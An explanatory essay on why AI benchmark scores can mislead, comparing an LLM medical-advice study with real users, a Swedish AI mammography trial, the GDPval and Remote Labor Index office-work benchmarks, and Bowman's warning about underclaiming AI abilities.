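A medical exam question describes the patient and leaves out most irrelevant details, while someone who feels ill at home has to decide which symptoms to mention. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this difference in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions worth considering in each case.

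The researchers then asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine themselves in these situations. They randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web search or their own knowledge.

When the models received the whole scenario, they named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The group without an assigned chatbot had 1.76 times the odds of doing so that the chatbot users had.

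Much of the loss happened before the model made any mistake. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important information, and the person added more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of all the conversations.

Relevant conditions appeared in participants' final answers only about half as often as in the conversations. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were relevant. Of the conditions participants listed, 38.7% were relevant, so participants were barely better than chance at picking out the relevant suggestions.

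The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The 94.9% figure is also for naming conditions, the easier of the two tasks. When the models had to choose the best course of action, they were right only 56.3% of the time, even when given the full scenario. Participants with a chatbot were right at most 44.2% of the time, about the same as those without one. For a patient, deciding whether to call an ambulance usually matters more than naming the condition, and a score for naming conditions alone would not have shown how weak the models were at choosing what to do.

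Tests without human participants did not predict these results. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 licensing-exam questions about the same medical conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on a topic where its users scored below 20%. They also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. The simulated participants did better than the real ones, and the two sets of results were only weakly related. τ-bench, the customer-service test, also uses a language model in place of the customer, so its scores may be too high for the same reason.

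Nobody in the study was actually ill, and people might describe their own symptoms more carefully than symptoms they have read about. The models date from 2024, and a newer one might get more of the missing information by asking better questions, but its users would still have to recognise good advice.

### Breast screening

A Swedish trial of AI in breast screening had better results, and it tested the whole process from the start. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in the Swedish programme. In the trial, software assigned each woman's images to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports results for nearly 106,000 women, randomly assigned to this system or the usual one. The table adds detection rates from the review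 *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of these cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rise in sensitivity is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.031), and it came without more false alarms. The second row, interval cancers, is closer to what patients care about. These cancers appear between screenings, were not caught by the last one, and are often fast-growing. They were 12% less common with AI, but the uncertainty ranges from a 35% fall to an 18% rise.

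Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the sum of that number and the interval cancers, so it can rise substantially without any fall in interval cancers. If AI had raised the number found at screening from 5.0 to 6.4 and left interval cancers at 1.76, sensitivity would still have risen to 78.4%. That rise is about two thirds of the improvement in sensitivity.

If all the extra 1.4 cancers per 1,000 women would otherwise have appeared before the next screening, interval cancers would have fallen by 1.4 per 1,000, but they fell by only about 0.2. Most of the extra cancers were therefore probably ones that the next screening would have found, that would have taken longer to cause symptoms, or that would never have caused any. Finding a cancer two years sooner can save a life, while finding one that would never have caused harm leads to unnecessary treatment, but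 both count as successes in the detection rate.

Gommers and colleagues planned the trial to check that AI did not make interval cancers more than 20% more common, and AI narrowly passed that test. To have an 80% chance of confirming a true 12% fall in interval cancers, a trial would need about 590,000 women in each group, eleven times as many as this one had. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), which is encouraging, but these numbers are also small. Screening aims to prevent deaths from breast cancer, and measuring that would take many more years.

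Whether or not these inferences hold, the radiologists had 44.2% less reading to do, which is valuable to a hospital with too few radiologists even if the number of interval cancers stays the same.

Other large studies support the same conclusion, though less strongly. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that replacing one of the two radiologists with AI did not reduce detection in a Swedish study, and that AI support raised detection by 13.8% in a Korean one. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes breast screening and colonoscopy as the areas with the strongest evidence of benefit. In both, the software works directly from images and does not depend on a patient's description.

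That alone doesn't guarantee success. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and worse than the AI alone. The Swedish programme also changed who read which images, so it did not rely only on radiologists knowing when to follow the software's advice.

### Office work

Two benchmarks of paid work, both published in autumn 2025, seem to contradict each other. One of them, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), collected tasks such as legal briefs and spreadsheets from professionals in 44 occupations, who had an average of 14 years' experience. Other professionals compared a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. The best model matched or beat the expert on 47.6% of tasks. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 did so on 70.9%.

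Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave AI agents complete freelance projects, and the best agent did only 2.5% of them to a professional standard. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the benchmark contains 240 projects in 23 fields, representing more than 6,000 hours of work, or about 25 hours each. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work and judge whether a paying client would accept it. Three evaluators vote on each project, and Scale Labs, which helped develop the benchmark, reports that they agree 94.4% of the time, so disagreement about quality is unlikely to explain the low scores.

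The scores have risen quickly since. Import AI (2026) reports that the best score reached 16.1% in July 2026. The Decoder attributes that score to Anthropic's Fable 5 and puts Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%.

Both benchmarks compare a model's work with a professional's, so the gap comes mainly from the choice of tasks. One difference between the tasks is length. GDPval's take an expert about seven hours on average. A model that succeeds on 71% of seven-hour tasks would succeed on about 29% of 25-hour tasks if its chance of a fatal mistake were the same in every hour. GPT-5.5, a later model from the same company as GPT-5.2, scored 6.3%, so length probably explains only part of the gap.

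The rest of the difference probably comes from the kind of work. GDPval's tasks mostly end in a document, a presentation or a spreadsheet, which language models are good at producing. The Remote Labor Index's freelance projects include architecture, animation, audio and three-dimensional design, where a model has to operate specialised software and judge the result by eye or ear. Mazeika and colleagues describe failures such as corrupt files, videos that stop too early, and amateurish work. GDPval is therefore a better guide than the Remote Labor Index to how models would do in accounting, but a worse one for animation.

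Neither score is the share of jobs that AI could take over. Both use self-contained projects with a written brief, which leaves out meetings, changes of plan and the work of finding out what the client wants. A model that often fails can still save time, however, if checking its work is quick. Suppose a project takes a person *H* hours, checking the model's attempt takes *r* hours, and the model succeeds with probability *p*. Someone who tries the model first and redoes the failures spends *r* + (1 − *p*)*H* hours on average, which is less than *H* whenever

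*p* > *r* / *H*.

If a project takes 25 hours to do and two hours to check, trying the model first saves time on average only if the model succeeds more than 8% of the time. Going from 2.5% to 16.1% therefore turns an average loss of time into a saving of about two hours per project. This calculation ignores the value of a partly finished attempt and assumes that the checker catches every failure.

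### The risk of underclaiming

Evidence that high scores overstate what models can do is easy to misuse to understate their abilities. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022), Samuel Bowman, then at New York University, warned that researchers who wanted to resist hype were making systems look worse than they were. His main example was a 2017 study in which adding a distracting sentence to a passage made reading systems give wrong answers. Other researchers kept citing it as evidence about the technology in general long after much better systems had replaced the ones in the study. Researchers had also chosen some test questions because models failed them, and Bowman objected to treating results on those questions as a measure of how models do on ordinary ones.

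Bowman thought this could do harm. People who underestimate AI systems will not prepare for what stronger ones might do, and researchers who keep announcing limits that soon disappear will lose the credibility they need to warn of serious problems.

Correct figures can go out of date quickly. By July 2026, nine months after the Remote Labor Index was released, its 2.5% figure was wrong by a factor of six as a measure of current AI. METR tested no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5 and warns that more recent models might perform differently. It also says it has not found a limit on what the models could do with feedback.

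Underclaiming now happens in mathematics too. Aaronson expects people to dismiss a proof over unused Lean code or small differences between its formal and written versions. Unused code has no bearing on whether the theorem is true, though a difference that changed the theorem would be a serious objection.

Bean and colleagues tested models that companies have since replaced, but their results may still apply to newer ones. Exam scores cannot show whether the replacements help patients more, because such scores did not predict the original failure. The study needed 600 responses for each model, and repeating it with a current model would test this directly.
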